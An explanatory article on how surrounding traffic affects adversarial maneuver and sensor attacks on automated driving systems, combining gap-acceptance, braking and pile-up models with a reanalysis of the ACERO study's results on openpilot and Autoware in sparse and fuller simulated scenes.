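# How surrounding traffic participants affect adversarial attacks on autonomous driving systems

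## Attacks on driving systems and the other road users around them

An attack on an automated driving system is a deliberate attempt to make a fully or partly self-driving vehicle behave unsafely. Some attackers tamper with the vehicle's sensor data. Others only need to drive another car nearby in a way that the software handles badly. In both cases, there are usually other road users and objects around, such as cars in the next lane, cyclists, pedestrians, parked vans and signs. They take no part in the attack, but they occupy space that the attacker or the target vehicle may need, and the target may hit them.

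Suppose an automated car is following another car along a city street, with a cyclist riding alongside the automated car on its right. The driver in front brakes hard. On an otherwise empty street, the automated car could brake, steer around the car in front, or do both. With the cyclist there, swerving right would mean hitting the cyclist.

If the driver in front braked in order to cause a crash, that car is the attacker vehicle. The automated car is the victim vehicle, which many papers call the "ego vehicle". The cyclist is a third party, meaning any road user or object in the scene, including road signs, that is neither attacker nor victim. Third-party vehicles that drive normally, without being controlled to cause a failure, make up the background traffic. One of the six test situations in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and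 colleagues, 2026) is almost the same scene: a lead vehicle brakes, and a third vehicle occupies the lane the victim might escape into.

### From sensing to control

A chain of software determines what the automated car does next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localization layer compares the data with a map to locate the car. The perception module then detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and velocities. In the street scene, it should report a car ahead and a cyclist alongside. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planning module chooses a path that avoids them, and the control module turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

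The cyclist can affect perception, prediction and planning. If the perception module misses the cyclist, the planner treats the cyclist's space as free. If the prediction module wrongly predicts that the cyclist will slow down, the planner may leave too little room. Even if both modules work perfectly, the planner has fewer safe paths to choose from than on an empty street, so a third party can change the outcome of an attack without being manipulated itself.

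Developers have been moving away from this division of labour. An end-to-end system trains one model to go from sensor data to driving actions. Tesla switched to such a system with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The distinction between modular and end-to-end systems is not sharp, because many end-to-end systems keep internal maps of occupied space or lists of detected objects and train them together with the final driving behaviour, as Guan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Separate modules make failures easier to trace, which helps researchers who study attacks. Two open-source systems appear repeatedly in this research: openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and Autoware, which *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) classes as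 modular.

### Who has to react

Openpilot and Autoware also differ in what they require of the person in the car. The usual terms come from the engineering body SAE, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. According to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 2 system continuously assists with both steering and speed while the driver remains fully responsible and keeps watch. A Level 4 system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver.

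When the car in front brakes, a Level 2 system may well brake too, but the human driver has to notice if it does not. In a Level 4 vehicle, no human is responsible for catching that failure. SAE assigns these roles based on how the system is designed, not how the driver behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road is still responsible for watching it. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, and one car can therefore operate at different levels on the same trip.

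Level 4 and supervised driving systems are both on public roads. Waymo has run a Level 4 ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas, since March 2025, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe several manufacturers' plans to sell supervised systems that do most of the driving in cities from 2026. Openpilot is also a supervised system, so if it crashes in a simulation with nobody at the wheel, the crash shows that the software needed help, but not whether an attentive driver would have provided it in time.

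### Maneuver attacks, sensor attacks and scenario generation

In a maneuver attack, the attacker's only tool is the way a nearby vehicle drives. *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a plausible path near the victim that makes it crash or leave the road. Plausibility matters because ramming the victim would work, but would also damage the attacker's car and invite prosecution. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the attacker vehicle to avoid hitting anyone, keep safe distances, obey signals and stay on the correct side of the road. Under these rules, surrounding traffic also constrains the attacker, who has to avoid hitting every additional car.

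A sensor attack changes the data that the victim's cameras, LiDAR or radar produce. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews physical attacks that stick a printed patch on a vehicle, wrap an object in a misleading texture or direct light at it from a distance. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model-level failure, such as a wrong classification, from a system-level failure, in which the whole vehicle departs from its safety or functional requirements. If a car's camera software misses a stop sign, that is a model-level failure. If the car then runs through the junction, that is also a system-level failure, but whether it hits anything depends on which other road users are there.

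The two families of attack differ in what the attacker does, not in which module fails. In one example from Song and colleagues, the attacker's vehicle drives in front of the victim and briefly blocks its view of a bend, and the victim continues straight into a wall. The victim's perception fails without anyone tampering with a sensor or altering an object.

Adversarial scenario generation is harder to tell apart from attack research because it uses many of the same methods. A computer searches for traffic situations in which a driving system fails. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the common techniques, including fuzzing (trying many altered inputs) and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward). In Li and colleagues' reinforcement-learning version, the learning program controls surrounding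 vehicles, and the victim is part of the environment it learns about. The purpose is to test the victim, so researchers don't have to assume that anyone would want to cause the crash. Their main concern is whether the situation could plausibly occur.

That difference in purpose affects what conclusions the results can support. If a generator steers three cars at once to box the victim in, the crash may expose a real weakness in the planner. But it is poor evidence of what one hostile driver could achieve in ordinary traffic, because the surrounding cars are in effect part of the attack. Dangerous driving also does not prove intent. Song and colleagues cite a Tesla on Autopilot that steered off the road when another vehicle passed it on the left, forcing the Tesla's driver to intervene, and they describe the passing maneuver as non-malicious.

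### Time to collision, and failures without a crash

Most of these searches need a number that falls as danger rises. The usual choice is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present velocity. For one car following another it is a simple division:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If the victim travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the car 30 metres ahead has slowed to 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The time to collision is therefore 3 seconds. If the car ahead had slowed to 5 metres per second at the same distance, the time to collision would be 2 seconds.

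Time to collision is limited as a measure of danger because it assumes constant velocity. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed have no finite time to collision, although few drivers would call that safe. The same is true of the cyclist and the victim in the street scene while they travel side by side, because they are not on course to meet. If the victim then moves right at 1 metre per second, with 1.5 metres between them, the time to collision suddenly becomes 1.5 seconds. The braking car set off the event, but the victim's own evasive action endangers the cyclist.

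Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. One option is a mission violation, which is a breach of a stated driving requirement, with or without a collision. Song and colleagues derived seven such requirements from NHTSA standards. Two concern the victim's position, such as staying in its lane. The other five concern its response to vehicles, people and objects, and the victim breaches them when time to collision falls below a threshold. For a Level 2 system following another car, the threshold is a human's reaction time plus the time the victim needs to stop under full braking. For the requirements that apply at Levels 3 and 4, it is the stopping time alone, because the system itself has to respond.

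A threshold of this kind can count situations in which the driver is still able to avoid a crash. Suppose, for illustration, that the reaction time is 1 second and the stopping time is 3 seconds, which gives a threshold of 4 seconds. The 3-second case above is then a violation. But if the car in front does not slow further, a driver who brakes fully after 1 second, with 20 metres of the gap left, matches its speed in another 1.5 seconds and ends up 12.5 metres behind it. Treating every mission violation as a crash would therefore overestimate the damage.

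Whether a violation also injures someone can depend on other road users. An attacked vehicle that swerves out of its lane on an empty road violates a requirement and may alarm its passengers. If the same swerve hits a cyclist alongside, it also causes an injury.

### Closed-loop tests and simulators

The easiest way to test a driving system is to feed it recorded sensor data and compare its proposed path with what an expert driver did. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving, uses the common term for this, open-loop evaluation. Its weakness is that the proposed path does not affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues note that a model may match the recorded path and still be unable to recover once it strays from it. In a closed-loop test, the victim's reactions do affect what happens next. Maneuver attacks can hardly be studied any other way, because they depend on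 how the victim reacts.

A closed-loop test lets the victim react to traffic, but the traffic may not react to the victim. In the *DriveE2E* (2025) benchmark, the victim drives freely while the other vehicles repeat recorded journeys and cannot respond to it. Bench2Drive uses traffic that reacts, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). This difference is a technical detail for most purposes, but it could decide the result when the effect of third parties is being measured. A recorded car will drive into a victim that has stopped unexpectedly, where a human driver might have braked, and a simulated driver with unrealistically good reflexes will avoid crashes that would happen on a real street.

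A reacting victim also disrupts the tester's timing. Rong and colleagues give the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. If the victim reaches the junction earlier or later than expected, the oncoming car passes at the wrong moment and the planned conflict doesn't happen. Their software adjusts the other vehicles during the test and keeps checking whether a third vehicle will block either party's path, or hit one of them, before they can meet. The need for this check suggests that uninvolved vehicles can prevent a planned conflict, at least in simulation.

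Nearly all of this work takes place in simulators, most often CARLA, an open-source program that models roads, vehicles, weather and sensors. Provoking crashes near real cyclists would be unethical, and accidents are rare in ordinary driving. Li and colleagues cite a Waymo figure of one accident per 210,000 kilometres on average. At that rate, 100 accidents would take 21 million kilometres of driving, and there is no reason to expect that any of them would involve an attacker. A simulator can also return a scene to an earlier moment and try a different maneuver, which an attack search must do many times. Most importantly, researchers can add or remove surrounding road users. Song and colleagues, for example, searched for attacks both in sparse scenes and in scenes with extra road users and varied weather.

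In its comparison of test methods, *DriveE2E* warns that models of reactive traffic may be unstable or unrealistic. Celik and colleagues recommend checking simulation results in closed-track trials, with human drivers acting as attackers.

### How much traffic is "more traffic"?

Celik and colleagues also list traffic density among the conditions that future attack searches should vary. "Heavy traffic" can mean high density, which is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, or high flow, which is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point in an hour. Flow equals density multiplied by average speed, so in a complete standstill flow is zero even though density is at its highest. Two very different roads can also have the same flow. If there are 20 vehicles per kilometre moving at 90 km/h, 1,800 pass each hour, and the same number pass if there are 60 per kilometre moving at 30 km/h.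 Each vehicle has an average of 50 metres of lane on the faster road and less than 17 on the slower one.

Density and speed affect an attack in different ways. Density determines how much room vehicles have to maneuver, while speed determines how quickly a gap closes and how hard an impact will be. A study that reports only flow leaves both unknown, and one that raises density without reporting speed may have changed both.

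It is unclear from the street scene whether other road users make attacks on driving systems harder or easier, and whether they change what gets hit when an attack succeeds. A cyclist beside the victim vehicle helps the attacker by removing an escape route. A van in the next lane might keep the attacker from getting into position. Dense, slow traffic might make each impact milder but put more people at risk of being hit.

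## What geometry and traffic theory predict

Extra road users leave the attacker vehicle fewer gaps to drive into, close some of the victim's escape routes, and give a vehicle that has left its path more things to hit. They also block sight lines, so that someone notices a danger late, which can favour either the attacker or the victim.

A rough way to combine these effects is to multiply three quantities:

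expected harm per attempt = chance that the attacker gets into position × chance that the victim then fails × harm when it fails

More traffic tends to lower the first quantity and raise the other two, so the geometry does not determine whether the product of the three rises or falls.

### Gaps for the attacker

Traffic engineers often describe lane changes with a gap-acceptance rule, under which a car moves over only if the gap it would enter exceeds a critical size. An attacker who must avoid all contact faces the same limit. *Estimating the Probability that a Vehicle Reaches a Near-Term Goal State* (2020) applies this rule to highway lane changes. *Sentinel* (2020), a system that advises drivers when to change lanes near a freeway incident, uses a model of the same kind. In Sentinel's model, the chance of completing the lane changes falls as the adjacent lanes get denser or the driver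 requires larger gaps. Traffic simulations agreed with the model to within 4% in most cases.

The simplest assumption about gaps is that vehicles arrive randomly and independently. The chance that a gap lasts longer than T seconds is then e^(−qT), where q is the flow in vehicles per second. The calculation below uses this formula with invented numbers, so it is only an illustration.

Suppose the attacker enters a lane only where the gap is longer than 4 seconds, which leaves about 2 seconds to the vehicle on either side. Suppose also that the victim can escape only into a 40-metre stretch of another lane, where traffic moves at 20 metres per second. Each vehicle takes 2 seconds to cross that stretch, so the chance that the stretch is occupied is 1 − e^(−2q). If the two lanes have the same flow and are independent, multiplying this by the chance of a gap longer than 4 seconds gives the probability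 that the attacker can get in and the victim cannot get out.

| Flow per lane (vehicles per hour) | Gap longer than 4 s | Escape stretch occupied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.110 |
| 600 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.146 |
| 730 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 1,200 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.128 |
| 1,800 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.086 |

On a nearly empty road, the attacker can almost always get in, but the victim almost always has room to escape. Heavier traffic often hems in both vehicles. Multiplying the attacker's chance of getting in by the victim's chance of being hemmed in gives e^(−4q) − e^(−6q), where q is the traffic flow in vehicles per second. This product is largest when e^(−2q) is two thirds, at about 730 vehicles an hour. A tester would therefore conclude that traffic helps the attacker after comparing 300 with 600 vehicles an hour, but that it hinders the attacker after comparing 1,200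 with 1,800.

The position of the peak depends heavily on the gap the attacker needs. If 2 seconds is enough, the peak moves to about 1,250 vehicles an hour. There is some reason to expect smaller gaps when the victim is automated. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026; not the Song of the 2023 attack study) models human drivers who cut in front of automated cars because they expect those cars to yield. These drivers are selfish, not malicious, and they accept a tighter gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human driver, who might contest it.

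Song then asks how often a driver meets a gap that is big enough to enter but small enough to force the car behind to brake. With exponentially distributed gaps, the answer is again one falling exponential minus another:

chance = e^(−λ × smallest usable gap) − e^(−λ × comfortable gap)

Here λ is the density divided by the share of the lane that vehicles leave empty, so it rises with density. The formula implies that the chance rises and then falls as density increases, as in the table. With illustrative values of 10 and 30 metres for the thresholds and 5 metres for vehicle length, the chance peaks at about 43 vehicles per kilometre. This agreement makes it less likely that the rise and fall is an accident of one set-up, but it does not confirm the numbers in either, because Song's formula concerns a single gap and the table concerns two lanes.

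### Where random arrivals fail

Random arrivals describe light traffic best. *Moment analysis of highway-traffic clearance distribution* (2017) reviews measurements that support exponential spacing in free-flowing traffic and cites other distributions that better fit jams and the transition into them. Song calls the exponential distribution a reasonable approximation for unsaturated flow and notes that the method works with any measured distribution. According to *Beyond corridor averages* (2026), simulations still make extensive use of random arrivals, which are unsuitable for complex traffic with several busy periods of different intensity.

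The exponential model fails partly because drivers follow each other. *Analysis of Queue Length Prediction from Probe Vehicles Problem* (2020) points out that it cannot represent small headways or high flows, and describes an alternative in which some vehicles travel in bunches at a constant headway while the rest keep larger distances.

When vehicles bunch, assuming random arrivals can overstate the attacker's opportunity in heavy traffic by a factor of more than two. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, the average headway is 2 seconds. If half the vehicles follow at exactly 1.5 seconds and the other half at 1.5 seconds plus a random extra that averages 1 second, the share of gaps longer than 4 seconds is about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for random arrivals. The more even spacing also leaves fewer long empty stretches, so the victim's exit is occupied about 85% of the time instead of 63%. The product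 of these two probabilities drops from 0.086 to about 0.035.

The table also uses a constant speed of 20 metres per second, but real traffic slows down as it gets denser. A 4-second gap is 80 metres long at 20 metres per second and only 20 metres long at 5 metres per second. The table also covers only single gaps, but an attacker can wait for a long enough one. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, with random arrivals, the chance that at least one of ten successive gaps exceeds 4 seconds is about 77%. Heavy traffic is therefore a weaker defence against an attacker who will accept any victim at any time than against one who needs a particular car at a particular place.

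### Braking, steering and the next lane

Once the attacker is in position, the victim's chances depend on how much room it has. A common starting point is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its safe following distance allows for the front car braking hard while the rear car speeds up during its response time and then brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The safe distance is how far the rear car travels while responding and braking, minus the front car's stopping distance.

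For attack research this distance is too cautious, because many situations that break the rule still leave time to avoid a crash. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, a program that generates dangerous test scenes, therefore remove the response time and let both cars brake as hard as they physically can. If both can brake equally hard, the result is a simple braking-limit distance:

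braking-limit distance = (rear speed² − front speed²) ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If the rear car can brake harder than the front car, the cars might touch while both are still moving, so Ruan and colleagues add a second condition and use the larger of the two resulting distances.

If a victim travelling at 20 metres per second is 8 metres behind an attacker vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, and both brake at 8 metres per second squared, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The victim needs 25 metres to stop and the attacker vehicle needs 14.1, so the initial gap would have to be at least 10.9 metres. Because both slow down at the same rate, the 8-metre gap shrinks at a constant 5 metres per second, and the cars collide after 1.6 seconds.

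The victim could still avoid the collision by steering. At a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it would move ½ × 4 × 1.6² = 5.1 metres to the side in 1.6 seconds, well over the width of a car. If the next lane is empty, the collision is therefore avoidable, meaning that some physically possible braking or steering would prevent it.

The next lane counts as "empty" only if it is clear behind the victim as well as alongside. A car behind the victim in that lane may also be travelling at 20 metres per second, with a driver who starts to brake only when the victim arrives there after 1.6 seconds. If both cars brake equally hard, that delay is the only difference between them. The other car covers 32 metres during the delay, so it hits the victim unless it started at least that far back. Adding the lengths of the two cars brings the blocked stretch to about 40 metres, the figure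 used in the gap example.

These numbers are optimistic for the victim because they leave out reaction time. A delay of half a second at 20 metres per second adds 10 metres to the distance it needs. The numbers also require a lot of grip from the tyres, which share it between braking and steering. If total acceleration cannot exceed 8 metres per second squared, a victim that accelerates sideways at 4 can brake at only about 6.9. The cars then meet after 1.4 seconds, and the victim has moved 3.9 metres sideways, which is still enough.

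The collision might not be avoidable under the limits that Ruan and colleagues set in their experiments. They allow the victim to brake at up to 3 metres per second squared and accelerate sideways at up to 2, and the other vehicle to brake at up to 4. Braking alone would require 38.5 metres, and steering would move the victim only about 2 metres sideways before contact, roughly the width of a car. Whether a collision counts as avoidable therefore depends partly on how hard the tester assumes a car can brake and steer.

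### Avoidable for two vehicles, unavoidable for three

Ruan and colleagues want scenes in which a better driving system could have avoided the collision. They compute a feasibility score for each moment of a simulation from the positions, sizes and speeds of the victim and the attacker vehicle. For this score, they compare the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two vehicles with the braking-limit distances. They also count in the victim's favor the sideways distance it could gain before the estimated time of first contact. A negative score is supposed to mean that no combination of braking and steering would have prevented the collision.

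The formula in their appendix has no term for a third vehicle. Suppose an attacker cuts in from the left while a cyclist rides on the victim's right. The formula counts the space on the right as free because it omits the cyclist. The resulting score can therefore rate the collision as avoidable even if the victim could avoid it only by hitting the cyclist.

The score can also err in the other direction. It credits sideways movement only if the two vehicles are already closing sideways. In the braking example neither car moves sideways, so the victim gets no credit for steering even if the next lane is free.

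Ruan and colleagues treat failures in feasible scenes as gaps in the software's competence. That inference is reasonable with two vehicles on an open road, but it is weaker in crowded scenes, such as their test with up to 50 added background vehicles, because even a perfect planner might have been unable to avoid the crash.

RSS itself takes other road users into account. One of its five basic rules is that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Formally, an evasive maneuver must avoid the threatening car, and its initial acceleration must respect the safety limits towards everyone else. Ruan and colleagues list this rule but base their score on the rules for following distance and sideways distance.

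Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why checking vehicles in pairs is often acceptable. In ordinary driving, each neighbour sets a limit on how much a car may accelerate, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. An escape route, however, has to be clear of every neighbour at once. The car ahead may rule out staying in lane, a van may rule out moving left and a cyclist may rule out moving right. The victim then has no way out, even though any one of them alone would have left one.

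A victim can be in this position without having made a mistake. The RSS paper shows a car surrounded by others and notes that nothing the car does can guarantee that it won't be hit. Such situations occur on any highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid them entirely would have to stay parked.

Traffic can also trap the attacker. Song's model includes an "escape gap", the distance from the merging car to the next vehicle behind it in its original lane. If that gap closes, the driver can no longer abandon the maneuver and drop back. An attacker who must avoid a crash has to consider that gap before starting to cut in.

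### Blocked sight lines

So far we have assumed that the victim vehicle knows where all other road users are. A parked van or passing lorry can block its view of some of them, and simple geometry determines which ones.

Place a sensor at the front of the victim, 2 metres to the side of a parked van. A pedestrian waits 1 metre beyond the far end of the van, 20 centimetres behind the line of its side. The line from the sensor to the pedestrian has to pass the van's far corner. By similar triangles, this happens only when the distance to that corner has shrunk to

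sideways clearance × distance of the pedestrian beyond the van ÷ distance she stands behind its side

or 2 × 1 ÷ 0.2 = 10 metres. She is then 11 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, even a car that brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop.

If the victim drives 1 metre further from the van, the sensor detects the pedestrian when she is 16 metres ahead, with 4 metres to spare. A car in the lane to the left could prevent the victim from moving over and so shorten its view of the pavement, even though the car itself blocks no sight line.

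An attacker could exploit such a spot by forcing the victim towards the van, or could create one, as in the 2023 attack study's example of an attacker vehicle that hides a bend in the road. Obstructed views can also prevent an attack, as when a lorry blocks the victim's camera from seeing a manipulated road sign. RSS also has a rule that vehicles should be careful where visibility is limited. A victim that slows down near parked vans has more time to react, but is also easier to overtake and cut in on.

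### What the victim hits

Swerving can cause a worse collision than the one it avoids. In the braking example, the victim would strike the car ahead at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. If it swerves instead, it enters the next lane at 7.2 metres per second, and a car still travelling there at 20 metres per second would hit it at a closing speed of 12.8 metres per second. For cars of equal mass, the energy available to do damage rises with the square of closing speed, so the second collision would involve more than six times as much. Even a slow impact may injure a pedestrian or cyclist.

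Pedestrians also need more space than their bodies occupy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider one standing in a residential street who might start to walk. With a half-second delay and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, she could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so cars must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. Each such circle reduces the space into which a victim could steer.

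Counting harm in this way can change whether traffic appears to make attacks worse. In the table, the chance that an attacker gets in and the victim cannot get out peaked at about 730 vehicles an hour. If the number of people at risk in each failure grows in proportion to flow, the expected harm peaks at about 1,480 vehicles an hour. As flow increases from the first peak to the second, attacks become less likely to succeed but their expected harm rises, which a study reporting only the success rate would not show.

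### Chain collisions

The vehicles behind the victim are at risk too. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (Groza, 2017) studies pile-ups with a deliberately simple model. Cars drive in a single lane at the same speed and with equal gaps until the first one meets an obstacle. Each driver starts to brake one reaction time after the driver in front.

The delays add up along the queue, but so does the available space. The tenth car starts to brake ten reaction times late and has ten gaps' worth of road in front of it. Every position further back therefore gains one gap and loses the distance that a car covers in one reaction time. The chain ends where the accumulated gain exceeds the braking distance, so that

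number of crashed cars < braking distance ÷ (gap − speed × reaction time)

At 130 km/h, the two-second rule gives a gap of 72 metres. Groza uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a braking distance of about 95 metres. Each car covers 54 metres before its driver reacts, so each position further back adds 18 metres of braking room, and the formula gives five crashed cars. With an extra delay of 0.4 seconds, the added room shrinks to a little over 3 metres per position and more than 25 cars crash. As the reaction time approaches 2 seconds, the added room disappears and in theory the chain never ends. Groza mentions a pile-up of 259 cars on a German motorway in 2009.

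In Groza's attack scenarios, someone has tampered with the cars' electronics to delay the brake lights or make the speedometer read too low. The model is also useful when the attack affects only the victim, because the victim can become the obstacle. Groza's obstacle is stationary from the start. If the victim brakes at the same rate as the cars behind it, its braking distance gives them extra room, and the same equations predict no crash as long as each gap exceeds the reaction distance. An attack that drives the victim into a wall or another car is therefore more likely to start a pile-up than one that only makes it brake.

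The formula gives very different results for the fast and slow roads compared earlier, although their flow is the same. If cars are 5 metres long, the gaps on the 90 km/h road are 45 metres and six cars crash. The gaps on the 30 km/h road are less than 12 metres, shorter than the distance a car covers in 1.5 seconds, so the formula sets no limit on how many cars crash. Every impact on that road would be at 30 km/h or less, however.

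Groza also simulated 60 cars approaching a junction in six lanes at 30 km/h. When the cars were going 1.5 km/h faster than their speedometers showed, more than 30 of them braked in time. When they were going 4.5 km/h faster and the drivers reacted 0.2 seconds late, only 5 stopped in time. Another 11 avoided a crash because nothing blocked their path, and the rest crashed.

The model leaves out much of what real drivers do, such as looking past the car in front, steering onto the shoulder and keeping unequal distances. Automated cars behind the victim may also react faster. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, one car crashes in the motorway example instead of five. The model is therefore better for showing how sensitive a pile-up is to small delays than for predicting how many cars an attack would damage.

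Groza concludes that drivers would need headways of 4 to 6 seconds, instead of 2 to 3, to stay safe when someone manipulates speed or reaction time. Longer headways would shorten pile-ups, but they could also create the gap of more than 4 seconds that the attacker in the first example was looking for.

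## One attack search run with and without extra road users

In the gap model, whether traffic helped or hindered the attacker depended on invented numbers. The most direct experimental comparison found is a 2023 study by Song and colleagues. Their program, ACERO, searches in a simulator for maneuvers by one hostile driver that make an automated car fail. They ran it 3,500 times with only the road users each test needed, and another 3,500 times with a few more road users and varied weather.

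ACERO found about 9% fewer failures in the second set of scenes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But one type of failure nearly doubled, and another fell by almost two thirds. The results apply to openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14.0, and later versions may behave differently.

### The victim's seven missions

Song and colleagues call the seven driving requirements "missions". They tested openpilot, a Level 2 system, on two of them and Autoware, which they class as Level 4, on the other five.

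| Mission | What the victim must do | Software | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| StayLane | Stay in its lane | openpilot | Roundabout |
| DriveAllowed | Keep out of restricted areas, such as pavements | Autoware | Roundabout |
| FollowCar | Follow the car ahead without getting too close | openpilot | Highway |
| ReactSO | Respond to static obstacles | Autoware | Intersection |
| ReactLC | Respond to vehicles that change lanes or cut in | Autoware | Highway |
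| ReactEV | Respond to oncoming vehicles that encroach on its path | Autoware | Intersection |
| ReactMO | Respond to pedestrians, cyclists, animals and other moving objects | Autoware | Intersection |

For each mission, ACERO calculates a safety margin that reaches zero when the victim fails. In StayLane and DriveAllowed, the margin is a distance; in the other five missions, it is the time to collision minus the required minimum. ACERO attacks one mission at a time because a maneuver that draws the victim towards another car may not help push it onto a pavement.

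Openpilot and Autoware never run the same mission. If extra traffic affects FollowCar and ReactLC differently, the reason could be the driving task, the software or the sensors. Openpilot used only a camera in these tests, although it can also use radar in a real car. Autoware had a camera, LiDAR and other sensors.

### The attacker's seven constraints

Five of the seven constraints are the rules already described: obey signals, stay on the correct side of the road, hit nothing, and keep a safe distance both when following and when changing lanes. The other two forbid the attacker from braking and accelerating at the same time and cap every steering, throttle and brake command at 60% of the maximum, so the attacker can't slam on the brakes in front of the victim.

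More nearby vehicles make only the collision and distance constraints harder to satisfy. An added car that is close enough can therefore rule out moves that would be allowed on an emptier road.

Song and colleagues also ran ACERO without the constraints to compare it with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier program that searches for dangerous maneuvers by vehicles around an automated car but does not require them to avoid hitting it. In 100 test cases without extra traffic, ACERO's attacker vehicle collided with the victim 24 times in FollowCar and 27 times in ReactLC. With the constraints, about 8% of runs in each mission had succeeded. It is unclear whether the 100 cases were for each mission or for both together, but the success rate at least roughly tripled either way. Traffic that stops an attacker from causing a crash without being in one may therefore do little to stop an attacker who is willing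 to hit the victim.

AV-Fuzzer found seven of the 28 distinct attack paths that ACERO discovered. The other 21 involved missions that AV-Fuzzer does not cover or finer steering than it can command, such as moving sideways within a lane.

### A search that moves one step at a time

ACERO builds an attack one command at a time. It divides the area that the attacker vehicle could reach next into a grid and picks a command for each square, combining steering with either throttle or braking. It tries each command in the simulator, records the victim's safety margin, and rewinds the scene to try the next. It discards commands that break a constraint, carries out the remaining command that leaves the victim the smallest margin, and looks for the next command in the same direction. The attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero. If that takes too many commands, ACERO starts again with the two cars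 in different positions and at different speeds.

A search like this may do worse in traffic for reasons that would not stop a human driver. An attacker might first have to drop back to get around another car, which gives the victim more room. ACERO can miss such a detour because it favours actions that shrink the margin at the next step. If it finds fewer attacks in traffic, that is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that fewer are possible.

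The number of attacks found also depends on how thoroughly the program searches. When Song and colleagues turned off guidance from the safety margin, ACERO found 16 violations in 700 runs in sparse scenes, or 2.3% (the paper reports 1.4%). With guidance, it found 179 in 3,500, or 5.1%, but each search took roughly four minutes instead of about four seconds. Neither percentage is the chance that a hostile driver would succeed on a real road.

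### Opposite changes in different missions

Song and colleagues ran 500 test cases for each mission in each set of scenes. Each case randomized the attacker vehicle, drawn from 27 models of sedan, SUV and truck, and both vehicles' starting positions and speeds. The sparse scenes had only the road users the mission needed, such as a car for openpilot to follow, and used the simulator's default weather. The fuller scenes added one road sign, one pedestrian, one vehicle and one cyclist, and drew the weather at random from distributions based on real-world data.

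| Mission | Violations, sparse scenes | Violations, fuller scenes | z | Collisions, sparse scenes | Collisions, fuller scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StayLane | 63 | 38 | −2.6 | 6 | 4 |
| DriveAllowed | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| FollowCar | 40 | 78 | +3.7 | 40 | 78 |
| ReactSO | 8 | 6 | −0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| ReactLC | 42 | 15 | −3.7 | 42 | 15 |
| ReactEV | 9 | 13 | +0.9 | 9 | 13 |
| ReactMO | 17 | 12 | −0.9 | 17 | 12 |
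| Total | 179 | 162 | −0.9 | 122 | 128 |

The counts come from the study, but the z column is calculated from them. Each z is the change in the violation rate divided by the typical size of a change produced by chance alone. If the extra road users made no difference, z would lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of such comparisons.

The total number of violations fell by 17, or 9.5% (9.4% in the paper). As a share of all runs, violations fell from 5.11% to 4.63%, or 0.49 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.51 points, so z is only 0.9. The counts are compatible with a change between a fall of about 26% and a rise of about 11%.

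FollowCar violations rose from 8% to 15.6% of runs, a change of 7.6 points, while chance would typically produce a change of 2.0. ReactLC violations fell from 8.4% to 3%, a change of 5.4 points, compared with about 1.5 from chance. With six missions to compare, a cautious reader might require a change about 2.6 times the typical chance variation (a z of 2.6) before ruling out chance. The changes in FollowCar and ReactLC are well above that threshold, and the fall in StayLane is right at it.

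Splitting the results by software is misleading because the totals hide differences between missions. With extra road users, Autoware's violations fell from 76 to 46, more than chance would explain (z about 2.7). ReactLC accounts for 27 of the 30 fewer violations, and the other missions together went from 34 to 31, so the drop is not good evidence that traffic protects Autoware in general. Openpilot's violations rose from 103 to 116, a change that chance could explain. That rise combines 38 more violations in FollowCar with 25 fewer in StayLane.

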